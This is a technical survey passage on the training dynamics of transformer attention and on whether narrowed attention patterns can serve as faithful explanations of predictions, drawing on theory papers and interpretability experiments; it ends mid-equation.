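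The strongest evidence against a late widening comes from the spread of attention logits in Pythia models, which Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) measured in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*. Late in training, the spread in some attention heads grew roughly as the cube root of training time (the sum of the learning rates over all steps), so ten times as much training would roughly double it. A wider spread normally means sharper attention, so these heads were still narrowing at a stage when JoMA predicts widening.

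This growth is also much faster than the ln ln *t* of *Scan and Snap*, and Liu and colleagues trace it to near-ties. In *Scan and Snap*, a distinct token settles the answer, so the error disappears quickly as the scores grow. In sufficiently varied data, there are always some inputs for which two candidates are almost equally good. If β is the spread of the logits, the share of inputs that remain undecided is proportional to 1/β, and so is the loss. The push on β is the slope of that loss:

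$$\dot\beta \propto \frac{1}{\beta^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta \propto t^{1/3}.$$

The derivation uses a simplified model that learns to imitate a much sharper one. It therefore applies to heads for which narrow attention is correct, and does not rule out the existence of other kinds of heads.

A head's attention to a word can rise and then fall during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traces one selected head in a 410-million-parameter model. The head gave 6% of its attention to a particular repeated word early on, 72% at step 3,000 and 34% at the end of training. In a 160-million-parameter model, the corresponding head's figure fell from 85% to 69% and then rose to 93%. These percentages cover only one word, and the attention that left it may have concentrated on another, so even the first head's attention may not have widened in JoMA's sense.

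## Trained embeddings and several heads: attention that narrows more than once

JoMA predicts that attention narrows once and then widens once. When the embeddings are also trained, attention can alternate between narrowing and widening, because training rearranges the embeddings each time the model learns to distinguish another token. With several heads, attention can also narrow in stages, one head after another.

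*Scan and Snap* cannot show either effect, because its model has one head and uses free tables of scores instead of trained embeddings and separate query and key matrices.

### Separate query and key matrices

In *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) keep the inputs fixed but train the query and key matrices separately. They use sign gradient descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam that moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only for the direction of each change.

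Each training example consists of two vectors, called patches because they imitate pieces of an image. One patch is a signal that points in opposite directions for the two labels. The other is random noise, so a model predicting the label should attend to the signal.

Li and colleagues prove that the training loss falls quickly, but the loss on new examples stays high and attention ends up entirely on the noise. The signal occupies a single coordinate, while each noise patch spans many coordinates that hardly overlap with those of other examples. Each training step changes every weight by the same amount, so the model's response to a noise patch grows by the sum of many changes, while its response to the signal grows by only one.

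Their simulation shows how attention gets there:

- By step 2, the value weights, which carry attended patches to the output, have begun to respond to the noise.
- By step 10, the query and key weights for the noise agree in sign. If a pair starts with opposite signs, both weights shrink until one crosses zero. Of 2,000 pairs, 1,035 agreed at the start and 1,967 at step 10.
- By step 40, the noise weights have determined the signs of the query and key weights for the signal, through a kind of majority vote over the training examples.
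- After that, the noise patch's attention to the signal falls exponentially to zero while the training loss is still high. The signal patch divides its attention equally for much longer before it also turns to the noise.

A free table has no counterpart to the agreement of signs, because each logit is one number instead of a product. The result also differs from scan and snap, because attention goes to a noise patch, which is distinct only because it occurs once, rather than to the signal, which is both distinct and frequent. Each of the signal's two versions occurs in about half the examples and only with one label.

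This depends on very strong noise. The theorem requires noise vectors that are longer than the signal by a factor on the order of the square of the number of examples, or roughly 10,000 for 100 examples. In experiments with Adam, the stages were similar, except that the last changes of sign did not occur with the usual momentum settings. On a noisy version of the MNIST handwritten digits, ordinary gradient descent gave a lower test loss than either method. The proof covers one head and two patches with a fixed final layer, so we can conclude little from it about text.

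### How training produces focus and dilution

*Focus and Dilution* trains the embeddings too. Its data come from a Markov chain in which the current token repeats with probability λ, and otherwise the next token is drawn at random from fixed token frequencies π. In the simplest version, one token is frequent and the others are equally rare. The model has one attention head and an output matrix, with no residual connection or MLP, and its last token can attend to itself. All weights start at small random values.

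At first, attention is almost uniform, so the model receives nearly the same mixture whatever the last token is. It can only learn how often each token occurs overall. This pulls all the embeddings into a single direction α, with lengths proportional to frequency:

$$w_i = \gamma_i\,\alpha, \qquad \gamma_i \propto \pi_i.$$

A token with a frequency of 0.75 then has an embedding 75 times as long as that of a token with a frequency of 0.01. The query and key matrices barely change in this stage because their gradients are products of several weights that are all still small.

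Training then approaches a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. The model predicts the overall frequencies after every token. From here, the query and key matrices grow exponentially and line up with α, so the attention logit of token *j* for query token *i* becomes

$$z_{ij} = s\,\gamma_i\,\gamma_j,$$

where *s* measures the strength of attention. The most frequent token has the largest γ, so attention shifts towards it for every query. This is the focus stage. The theorem says that attention would go entirely to this token as *s* grew without limit, but the analysis only holds while the query and key matrices are small. It therefore establishes the direction of the shift and not how far it goes.

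The shared embeddings force this shift as a compromise. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the token frequencies are 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01. The most frequent token follows itself 95% of the time, but the model predicts only 75%. More attention on that token raises this prediction and reduces the loss. After any other token, the frequent one follows only 15% of the time, so the same shift makes the prediction worse. Because all the embeddings point the same way, the model cannot raise attention on the frequent token for one query and lower it for another. It raises attention on that token for every query because the frequent token is the query three quarters of the time.

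A free attention table would not have this constraint. Putting these frequencies into the paper's gradient formula gives the following attention on the most frequent token. The amount of growth in each case is arbitrary.

| Frequency of the query token | At the start | Embeddings in one direction | Free attention table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 75% | 99.6% | 95% |
| 0.19 | 75% | 90% | 43% |
| 0.05 | 75% | 80% | 65% |
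| 0.01 | 75% | 76% | 73% |

Only the direction of change can be compared between the last two columns. With a free table, the three rarer tokens would turn away from the frequent one immediately.

In the dilution stage, the embeddings adjust. With *d* tokens, of which token 1 is the frequent one and *r* stands for any of the others, the paper proves that

$$(1-\pi_1)\,\gamma_1 - (d-1)\,\pi_1\,\gamma_r \;\propto\; e^{ct}$$

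for some positive constant *c*. This quantity is zero when the embeddings are proportional to frequency, so the formula describes them moving away from that arrangement. If $\gamma_r$ shrinks to zero, all of token *r*'s attention logits as a query vanish, and its attention on the frequent token falls back to that token's share of the text. If $\gamma_r$ becomes negative, attention on the frequent token falls further.

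The formula is also consistent with both embeddings growing at different speeds, and it comes from an approximation near the saddle point, where attention has barely begun to focus. The evidence that the rarer embeddings shrink after attention has focused strongly therefore comes from the experiments.

While all embeddings are still on one line, the model can separate the frequent token from the rest but cannot tell equally rare tokens apart. Training reaches another point where the gradient is zero, and to a first approximation nothing pushes it away. A small difference in frequency between the rare tokens makes this point unstable. In the paper's three-token example, the two rare tokens have frequencies that differ from their average by δ in opposite directions. The resulting instability opens a new embedding direction at a rate proportional to δ, so halving δ would roughly double the time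 needed to escape.

The model can then distinguish the rare tokens, and the process may start again among them. The paper offers this repetition as a hypothesis. Its theorems cover one cycle, and the calculation for the new direction covers only three tokens.

### The synthetic run and the text traces

The synthetic experiment uses four tokens with frequencies 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01, though an appendix describes frequencies that halve from each token to the next. The training set has 100,000 sequences of 20 tokens, and the embeddings have 256 dimensions.

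The embedding and output matrices quickly collapsed to one direction while the query and key matrices stayed close to their random starting values. Between steps 350 and 550, all four query tokens gave more attention to the most frequent token. After that, the most frequent token concentrated its attention on itself and the other three reduced their attention to it, the pattern a free table would have developed from the start. The embeddings of the rarer tokens shrank and then grew in a new direction. The remaining tokens later repeated the cycle, this time centered on the second most frequent token.

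This is good evidence for the order of the stages, but weaker evidence for their speed. The theory assumes ordinary gradient descent with very small steps, while the experiment used Adam, which changes the growth rates.

The same simplified model followed a similar sequence on WikiText and on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories. In the WikiText example, attention from the word "continue" first spread out, then focused on whitespace, then spread out again and finally settled on "continue" itself. The embedding of the whitespace token kept growing, while those of other tokens shrank for a time. In TinyStories, the model also attended to frequent tokens such as "the" and "a" before losing that focus.

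These traces follow only a few tokens. Even some of the most frequent tokens' embeddings shrank, which the paper attributes to differences between batches in a single pass through the data. The first dilution in the WikiText trace also doesn't correspond to any of the four stages.

The final focus on the query token may depend on the architecture. The model has no residual connection, so the query token can reach the output layer only through attention. In a standard transformer, attention would not need to focus on the query token for this reason. Attention also widens in this model even though it has no MLP, so widening can occur without the nonlinearity that JoMA uses to explain it.

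### Why frequent tokens gain attention in one account and lose it in the other

In scan and snap, common tokens lose attention from the beginning, but in the focus stage the most frequent token gains attention, even though it is common in the same sense because it can precede any next token. The two models make different assumptions.

| | Scan and snap | Focus and dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Token frequencies | Differ between sequence classes | The same in every long sequence |
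| Useful evidence | Distinct contextual tokens | The last token |
| Attention to the last position | No | Yes |
| Trained weights | Two tables of scores | Embeddings, query, key and output matrices |
| Starting weights | Zero | Small random values |
| L2 normalisation | Yes | No |

Much of the difference comes from the data. In a long Markov sequence, token frequencies are the same whichever token comes next, so every token is common and there are no distinct tokens for attention to concentrate on. This also violates Tian and colleagues' assumption that classes overlap only weakly.

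If the sequences were infinitely long, attention in the scan-and-snap model would not change on these data. Every class would produce the same mixture, so the output table would learn to respond only to the direction of that mixture. The normalised mixture already points in that direction, so a small shift in attention would not change the model's output. Scan and snap therefore makes no prediction here that the focus stage could contradict.

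Trained embeddings explain why even the rarer query tokens focus on the frequent one. With a free table, the same data would shift their attention away from it, as the calculation above shows. So distinct tokens have no advantage on this data, and the shared embeddings temporarily give the most frequent token one.

Tian and colleagues prevent self-attention by blocking only the last position, so the model can still attend to any earlier copies of the same token. In a very long sequence, blocking one position makes almost no difference. It can matter in the experiment's 20-token sequences, where a rare last token may have no earlier copy.

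The starting weights do not explain the opposite directions either, because attention starts almost uniform in both models and the output weights move first. But small random starting weights do matter for the cycle, because they give one embedding direction time to dominate before attention grows. Larger weights could leave several directions in place and weaken the compromise.

The two accounts conflict in what they suggest about real text. "The", "a" and whitespace occur with many next tokens, so they are common tokens, and scan and snap implies they should lose attention from the start. The traces instead show them gaining attention for a while. One could test this properly by training two models on the same text, one with free tables and one with ordinary embeddings, and averaging the attention on frequent words over many query tokens.

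Attention can also look frozen for different reasons. In scan and snap, it slows down because little prediction error is left. Near a saddle point, the error can still be large, but the updates it produces cancel out. With λ at 0.8 and the four frequencies above, a model that predicts only overall frequencies has a loss of 0.73, while the lowest possible loss is 0.30. If the loss is still well above what the model could reach, a frozen attention map doesn't show that attention has finished changing.

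### Several heads learn the strongest pattern first

Tian and colleagues suggest treating multiple heads as copies of the one-head model with different starting weights. This leaves out the fact that the heads in a layer add their outputs together and share one prediction error, so once one head has learned a pattern, the others receive less signal to learn it.

In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) studied this with a task in which the next token depends on the previous 12 tokens, split into three groups of four positions. Each group affects the next token through its own matrix, and the nearest group has the strongest effect. The heads therefore have to select tokens by position, which the model in *Scan and Snap* cannot do.

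Yüksel and colleagues trained a transformer with one block and three heads. Attention was uniform at the start, and by step 60 all three heads focused mainly on the strongest group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group while the other two remained on the first. By step 1,000, each head attended to a different group. They describe this as competition followed by cooperation.

They also trained models that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full model's predictions first came close to those of the 4-token model, then the 8-token model and finally the 12-token model. The full model therefore learned to use each group of tokens at about the same time as it learned to attend to that group.

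The analysis of the stages uses a simpler regression problem in which each pattern consists of one position. If the heads start almost alike, they receive almost the same gradients and all move to the strongest pattern. Each of the *h* heads then supplies 1/*h* of the required output. The difference between heads grows at most exponentially from its starting size, so the closer they start, the longer they are guaranteed to stay together.

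When one head leaves for the next pattern, the others have to make up for its contribution. Let $A_1$ be the matrix that the first pattern requires, *V′* the value matrix of the departing head, and *a* the attention this head still gives to the first position. The best value matrix for each remaining head is

$$V = \frac{A_1 - aV'}{h-1}.$$

With three heads, each remaining head's share rises from one third to one half as *a* falls to zero. While *a* is falling, the departing head already produces outputs for the second pattern but still applies them partly to the wrong position. The other heads cancel this error. Yüksel and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in a minimal transformer trained on the original task.

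The heads need to start with some difference between them. When all three heads started exactly alike, the model learned only the first pattern. The number of stages also depends on how much the patterns differ in strength. When all three patterns were equally strong, the model learned them in two stages instead of three, first one pattern and then the other two together.

A smaller training set also reduced the number of stages. With 600 sequences, the model concentrated on the first two groups and gave little attention to the third, even after its feature matrices had begun to fit noise in the training data. Longer training did not make up for the smaller training set.

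The proofs cover less than the experiments. They use a squared loss and assume that inputs are independent and patterns do not overlap. The theorem for the second stage also assumes that the departing head starts with a slight bias toward the second pattern and never returns to the first. The theory supplies a suitable starting point for each stage, so the proofs do not follow a single training run from beginning to end.

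### Thresholds in the amount of data

Training time and the amount of data are easy to confuse when a model sees new examples at every step. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separate them by training each model on a fixed number of sequences. They trained BERT-Small from random weights on text from books and Wikipedia, with five runs for each dataset size, and took the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run.

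They then measured how often the best head linked a word to its grammatical parent, such as "cat" to "sat" in "the cat sat". This score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, and the validation error changed abruptly along with it. Others had observed a sharp rise in grammatical attention during training, and it also appears across datasets of different sizes.

To find out whether such a change can be a true threshold, Catteau and colleagues analyse a simplified model. Each sequence has one relevant token among random ones, and the heads must find it by a hidden signal. In one version, the signal has a constant part and a part that changes sign at random between sequences. A head that looks for the positive sign tends to miss the negative one, so the model needs two different heads to use the changing part.

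The amount of data here means the number of sequences divided by the token dimension. Both heads learn only the constant part when this ratio is below a critical value, and they split, with one head for each sign, when it is above. With several signals of different strengths, each signal has its own threshold, and the heads learn them from strongest to weakest as the amount of data grows.

This resembles the stages that Yüksel and colleagues found, but Catteau and colleagues derive it by calculating which heads minimise the training loss, including a penalty on large weights. The calculation doesn't depend on how long training takes to reach those heads. If the heads are identical at that minimum, more training on the same data will not produce useful specialisation.

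Heads can also differ without specialising. When the penalty on large weights is weak and the dataset size falls within a certain range, the two heads fit different random details of the training data. Their attention patterns differ, but neither head has learned the part of the signal that changes sign.

In one limiting case, the same quantity sets the thresholds in data and in time. Let *C* measure how steeply the loss curves downwards in the direction of the strongest signal. If ρ is the strength of the penalty, *D* the token dimension and ε the size of the starting weights, the critical amount of data α and the training time τ until the heads specialise are approximately

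$$\alpha \approx \frac{\rho}{C}, \qquad \tau \approx \frac{1}{C}\,\ln\frac{\sqrt D}{\epsilon}.$$

Doubling *C* halves both. The formulas cover only the first specialisation, and they compare training on a fixed dataset under a very strong penalty with training on a stream of new data with no penalty. They therefore explain why the two kinds of threshold can be related, but they can't be used to convert a dataset size into a training step for BERT.

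The thresholds in the simplified model depend on replica symmetry, an assumption from statistical physics that has not been proved for this problem, although simulations with 2,000 to 6,000 dimensions agreed with the predictions. The model also has no trainable output layer, so it cannot include the effect of the learning-rate ratio.

The BERT experiment is further from the theory, because a finite model can show a steep rise but not a mathematically sharp threshold. Stopping at the lowest validation loss also doesn't guarantee that the model has reached the minimum the theory describes. Catteau and colleagues propose training to convergence with different methods and checking whether grammatical heads appear at the same dataset size. If they do, the amount of data is a more likely explanation for the change than the path training takes.

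## Whether the narrowed pattern can be read as a selection rule

Once attention has narrowed onto "cat" and "dog", the pattern looks like a rule: given the query token "the", look for "cat" or "dog" and ignore the rest. Such a rule would describe in plain words how the model chooses between "mat" and "rug". To count as an explanation, it has to meet three conditions:

- The attended tokens drive the prediction, so that removing "cat" makes "mat" less likely.
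- The rule stays the same under training choices that should not matter, such as the random seed or the learning rate.
- It leaves out little that matters. If "kitten" would have settled the answer just as well, a rule that mentions only "cat" is incomplete.

### The ranking in the attention table

In the one-layer model, the rule for "the" is one row of the attention table *Z*. Tian and colleagues prove that during training, every distinct token's logit in this row rises, and a common token's logit falls if it is the only common token. With several common tokens, the second result needs further conditions.

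Frequency determines how far each distinct token rises. For a distinct token *l* of class *n*, their equations give

$$\dot z_l = \eta_Z\,\xi_n\,f_l^2,$$

where $f_l$ is the token's normalised weight and $\xi_n$ is the push towards the distinct tokens of that class. A frequent token starts with a larger weight, so its logit rises faster, which increases its weight further. For two distinct tokens of the same class, *a* and *b*, whose logits start at zero, Theorem 3 gives

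$$\frac{f_a^2}{f_b^2}-1=\left(\frac{P_a^2}{P_b^2}-1\right)e^{2z_a},$$

where $P_a$ and $P_b$ are their frequencies in the class. In the working example, *a*₁ is twice as frequent as *b*₁. By the time its logit reaches 1, it receives 4.8 times as much attention. The row for the shared query token then has these values.

| Contextual token | Logit | Attention before training | Attention now |
|---|---|---|---|
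| *a*₁ | 1.00 | 40% | 80% |
| *b*₁ | 0.12 | 20% | 17% |
| *s* | −2.24 | 40% | 3% |

In the attention row, the distinct tokens have more weight than the common one, and the frequent distinct token has more weight than the rarer one. This is the best case for reading attention as a selection rule.

Even here, the row shows how much attention each token receives but not which answer it supports. Tokens *a*₁ and *a*₂ have the same high logit although they lead to different answers, which only the output table *Y* shows. Early in training, *s* receives as much attention as *a*₁, but its scores for the two answers are equal by symmetry, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Using both tables, we can calculate exactly how much each token contributes to the prediction. This simple calculation no longer works in a deeper transformer, because later layers transform the mixture.

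### Tokens that the ranking leaves out

In the example, *b*₁ is as good evidence as *a*₁, since neither ever occurs with another answer, yet *b*₁ receives about a fifth of the attention. The difference is due only to frequency. Tian and colleagues point out that attention may pick only one or two of ten relevant contextual tokens, which they see as a possible first step in combining tokens into larger concepts across layers. As a selection rule, the pattern may give little attention to highly informative tokens.

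The full row shows more than an attention map of a single sentence does. Suppose a sentence contains *b*₁ and *s* equally often, but no *a*₁. The softmax divides attention among the tokens that are present, so *b*₁ gets 91%. The logits therefore make *b*₁ the second choice after *a*₁, which is easy to miss in sentences that contain both.

Redundant tokens also make it harder to test whether attention drives the prediction. As *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains, moving attention between two tokens with the same value vector leaves the output unchanged. In Vashisht and Ramaswamy's theory, all distinct tokens of a class have the same output scores, so the prediction is the same however a given amount of attention is divided among them. Deleting the most attended token may also change little, because attention can shift to an equivalent one. The deletion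 would then wrongly suggest that the model was not using that token.

### Faster query-key learning on annotated text

In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy compared attention with annotations of the relevant tokens in three datasets. SQuAD contains questions about passages of text, and the relevant tokens are the words of the answer. The subject-verb agreement task is to decide whether a verb should be singular or plural, which depends on its subject. HateXplain is a hate speech dataset in which people marked the words that justify each label.

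The SQuAD model had six layers, and the models for subject-verb agreement and HateXplain had one. Each baseline used a single learning rate. A second version of each model multiplied the rate for the query and key weights by 20 for SQuAD, 100 for subject-verb agreement and 30 for HateXplain. As the theory predicts, these faster-training weights learned more of the task, and attention became sharper.

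Their main measure is the share of cases in which at least half of the attention falls on the relevant tokens. They also used two tests that do not depend on the annotations. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of the model's predicted answer for the full input *x*, and let *R* be a fixed percentage of tokens with the most attention. Then

$$\text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(R),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus R).$$

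Sufficiency is the drop in the answer's probability when the model sees only the most attended tokens, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those tokens are removed, so a high value is good. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 with the full input, 0.8 with only the most attended tokens and 0.3 without them, sufficiency is 0.1 and comprehensiveness is 0.6.

The table gives the baseline result followed by the result with faster query-key learning, averaged over five runs.

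| Dataset | Cases with concentrated attention | Test score | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 12.65% → 42.95% | 56.1 → 56.9 | 0.69 → 0.59 | 0.38 → 0.53 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 41.67% → 76.85% | 92.4 → 93.4 | 0.24 → 0.15 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
| HateXplain | 0% → 43.5% | 55.7 → 56.9 | 0.41 → 0.32 | 0.40 → 0.48 |

Attention moved strongly towards the relevant tokens, while the test scores hardly changed. The increases in the first column are far larger than the variation between runs. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also improved on every dataset, but the 95% confidence intervals of the two versions overlap on every dataset except SQuAD. The uncertainty is especially large for subject-verb agreement, where the baseline's sufficiency is 0.24 ± 0.17.

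On SQuAD, the sufficiency scores show that a model with faster query-key learning still loses 59 percentage points of probability when given only its most attended tokens. Its predictions evidently depend on many of the other tokens too, so the most attended ones do not amount to a complete rule. Part of the loss may come from the test, which gives the model fragments unlike the text it was trained on.

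The narrowing looks less dramatic on another of the paper's measures, the average share of attention on relevant tokens, which rose from 6% to 10% on SQuAD and from 10% to 19% on subject-verb agreement. These averages seem too low to fit the table, because if at least half of the attention goes to relevant tokens in 77% of sentences, the average share must be at least 38%. The gap probably arises because the average uses attention rollout, which combines attention across layers. According to the formula in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), rollout treats the residual connection as if half of each token's attention went to the token itself. In a one-layer model, this halves the attention on all other tokens, which would reduce a share of 38% to 19%.

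The share of cases with concentrated attention rose much less in deeper HateXplain models, from 4.5% to 9.9% with two layers and from 8.9% to 12.9% with four. The large jump from zero therefore seems to depend on having a single layer, the case closest to the theory.

Attention can also match human annotations without driving the prediction. A model can attend to the words that people marked and still get the answer wrong. With faster query-key learning, the correct class had a probability below one half in about 30% of the HateXplain cases with concentrated attention. Vashisht and Ramaswamy warn that sharper attention, or closer agreement with annotations, does not necessarily make a faithful explanation, and that nobody should rely on it alone when the stakes are high.

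### Confident predictions with weak attention

The baseline HateXplain models never put half of their attention on the marked words, yet they were about as accurate as the models that often did. Vashisht and Ramaswamy examined this mismatch more closely on synthetic data, using heatmaps of test cases. The horizontal axis is the share of attention on distinct tokens, the vertical axis is the probability of the correct answer, and the shading shows how many cases fall in each area. If attention could be read as a selection rule, most cases would lie in the top right corner.

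The data had four classes with ten distinct tokens each, plus ten common tokens, in sequences of 64 tokens. All models were trained until the loss was at most 0.001. In the models with a collapsed output layer, most cases had confident predictions and strong attention. In the fully factorised model, many cases had confident predictions but weak attention. Faster query-key learning shifted cases towards stronger attention in all four versions of the model.

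The query token may explain some of the cases in the top left, since it differs between classes and is enough by itself to determine the answer. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Vashisht and Ramaswamy's equations omit that token and still allow a nearly perfect prediction with 12% of the attention on distinct tokens.

A model can therefore rely entirely on "cat" while its attention map puts most of the weight on "sat" and "on". A selection rule read from that map would be wrong, even though the model's prediction is right.

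### Changing the learning rate or the random seed

A selection rule is of limited use if it changes whenever someone retrains the model. When Tian and colleagues trained with Adam on their two-class dataset at three learning rates, attention settled on a different subset of the distinct tokens each time. Reading the three attention maps as rules would therefore give three different rules for the same data.

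Tian and colleagues describe this as a tunable inductive bias. The selection may change because Adam rescales updates, which can remove much of the advantage that frequent tokens have under ordinary gradient descent. Every distinct token also identifies the answer, so the model can predict it from whichever one it selects. The researchers show the patterns for only one of the two classes, so the experiment establishes that the selection can change but not how often it does.

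Even with ordinary gradient descent, starting values can decide between similar tokens. In the theory, the distinct token with the larger initial product of frequency and $e^{z}$ pulls ahead. If two tokens have frequencies of 0.21 and 0.20, the rarer one pulls ahead if its initial logit is just 0.05 higher. To overtake a token that is twice as frequent, a token needs an initial logit 0.69 higher. In an ordinary transformer, the initial logits vary randomly around zero, so the order of tokens with nearly equal frequencies is partly random.

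In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention patterns vary between random seeds. They trained each of their smaller GPT-type designs 50 times. For every head in one model, they found the most similar head in the same layer of another, comparing attention maps on 100 prompts. A similarity of 1 means the maps have the same pattern. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. It also fell sharply as prompts became longer.

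These figures probably overstate the agreement, because choosing the best match raises the score even if the heads have little in common. Attention maps can also be similar for uninteresting reasons, such as most heads attending to the first token. But heads with different maps can still have the same function. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads following the same rule, attending to the previous token, appeared at around the same training step in different Pythia runs but in different places in the network.

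Bali and colleagues also found that switching from Adam to AdamW, a version with separate weight decay, made heads more consistent in their eight- and twelve-layer models with MLPs. As in the Adam runs, a choice that hardly changed predictive performance affected which attention patterns the model learned.

Sharper attention may even be less consistent between seeds. Faster query-key learning sharpens attention by making the query-key product larger, and layers with larger query weights tended to be less consistent. That correlation across layers does not show that the larger weights cause the inconsistency. One could test this by training several seeds at each learning-rate ratio and comparing which tokens the models select in the same sentences. Vashisht and Ramaswamy's averages over five runs are not enough, because models with equally sharp attention may still select different tokens.

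### The dispute over attention as explanation

Since 2019, researchers have argued about whether attention explains a model's predictions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) summarises two early challenges. Jain and Wallace found attention patterns that differed greatly from the learned ones but produced identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended tokens often had little effect, and that removing tokens with little attention sometimes had a large effect.

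According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), the critics required attention to agree with other measures of importance and to be exclusive, meaning that no different pattern should support the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter disagreed with the second requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarizes them as treating attention as one plausible explanation, not necessarily the only one, and proposing to test whether a pattern is plausible for the model in question.

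An alternative attention pattern that a researcher constructs by hand may be one that training would never produce. Vashisht and Ramaswamy compare patterns that training did produce, and these differ greatly at nearly the same accuracy. But their models also have different output weights, so each pattern could still correctly describe its own model. The differences between the patterns therefore count more against treating attention as a description of the task than against treating it as a description of one particular model.

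People still use attention as an explanation, but recent studies increasingly test it by intervening in the model or its input. For example, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) applies attention to sentences in legal cases and checks the resulting explanation by removing the most attended sentences.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention logits of function words and punctuation in four language models. At the strongest setting, attention on these tokens rose by 16–24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models, and seemed to get worse in the larger one. In OPT-1.3B, they improved in some cases and worsened in others. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but does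 not control it.

That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Each LLaMA test used only two random seeds, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention at a distance of five tokens but not at the longer distances where they found no benefit. They added the same bonus in every head and layer, so their experiment tests whether function words in general need more attention rather than whether a particular head has found the right token.

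Individual heads are more informative than their average. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) removed random parts of the input and measured how the probability of the model's response changed. They then fitted one coefficient per head, so that a weighted sum of attention would predict the effect of removing a piece of text. For a new response, the method needs only the attention weights and these coefficients. It performed about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every response, with much less computation, even where a simple average of attention was quite inaccurate.

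In one example, a model answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football game. One head attended to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the text. Attention therefore contains information about what drives a response, but it takes experiments on the model to learn which heads to trust. The coefficients also come from removing text, so they can underrate a token that has an equivalent elsewhere in the input.

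### Sparser query-key structure in Pythia

A selection rule can be based on a token's position or properties rather than its identity. According to *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), earlier research found that some heads in BERT attend to a fixed relative position or a particular grammatical relation. A head in a large model could likewise attend to any token with a certain property, such as being a person's name.

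Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, looked for such rules in the product of the query and key matrices. A singular value decomposition splits this product into pairs of directions, $u_k$ and $v_k$, each with a strength $\sigma_k$. If *q* represents the query token and *x* a contextual token, the attention logit becomes

$$z=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(q\cdot u_k)\,(v_k\cdot x).$$

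Each term can work as a small rule: if the query token has property $u_k$, attend to tokens with property $v_k$. One term can cover many tokens, whereas the free table in *Scan and Snap* needs a separate entry for each pair of tokens. If only a few terms matter for a given choice, the rule is also much easier to read.

In a toy model with known features, the singular vectors lined up with the features the head needed, starting with the most important pair. Franco and colleagues prove that the match is exact for a single pair if the features are spread evenly in all directions.

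They then followed Pythia-160M through 130 training checkpoints on a task that involves identifying an indirect object, as in a sentence where one of two named people gives something to the other. For heads that earlier research had linked to this task, they took the logit of the attended token minus the average logit of the other tokens and split the difference into terms. Many terms contributed early in training, but later one to four were typically enough to account for the whole difference. This concentration disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the strengths the same, so it does not simply reflect a few very strong directions. The largest contributions often came from some of the weakest directions.

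This differs from the narrowing in scan and snap. The calculation behind a logit became sparser, but attention did not necessarily concentrate on fewer tokens. For example, a head could use one property to attend to ten names, or combine many properties to attend to a single name.

The count of one to four can also understate how many terms are large. It is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total, and terms with opposite signs can cancel. If the contributions are 5, 4 and −4, the total is 5 and one term is enough, although the other two are almost as large. A separate sparsity measure that ignores signs also showed the change during training, so cancellation cannot explain all of it. Some heads were much less sparse than others, and all of them came from a set whose function was already known.

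Franco and colleagues did not examine features directly in the real models, though they cite earlier studies in which directions found this way were interpretable and affected performance. The query-key product also describes only how the model selects tokens. As with the table *Z*, one needs the output side to know what the model does with a selected token. Because the Pythia results follow one model through training, they don't show whether a run with another seed would arrive at the same rules.

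## Whether attention commits too early

Attention can narrow onto the wrong tokens if it narrows before there have been enough training examples to tell which ones are reliable. Suppose that "on" happens to appear only before "mat" in the first thousand examples. It then looks as distinctive as "cat", and attention may settle on it. In later examples, "on" also appears before "rug". The early mistake does little harm if attention quickly moves to "cat", but attention has committed too early if it stays with "on" for much of the remaining training.

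Narrowing in the first hundred steps is harmful only if the selected tokens are unreliable and attention is slow to move away from them. The equations in *Scan and Snap* give reason to expect this slow recovery, but the experiments closest to the question do not isolate it.

### Why recovery could be slow

Attention freezes because the output layer has fitted the training data, which can happen even when attention has selected the wrong token. If "on" only precedes "mat" in the training set, the model can fit the data by attending to "on", and the error fades just as it would if the model attended to "cat". Further training on the same data then produces no new error to correct the selection.

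New data can raise the error again. Wang (2025) shows in *Attention Saturation and Gradient Suppression at Inflection Layers* that a confident wrong prediction produces a near-maximum error at the output. But the exceptions may be rare. If "on" misleads the model in 1% of examples, those examples contribute little to the average gradient even when each error is large.

The tokens that attention has dropped also respond weakly to that push. For one training example with a long context, Tian and colleagues' equations give

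$$\dot z_l = \eta_Z\,f_l\,\Big(g_l - f_l\sum_j f_j g_j\Big),$$

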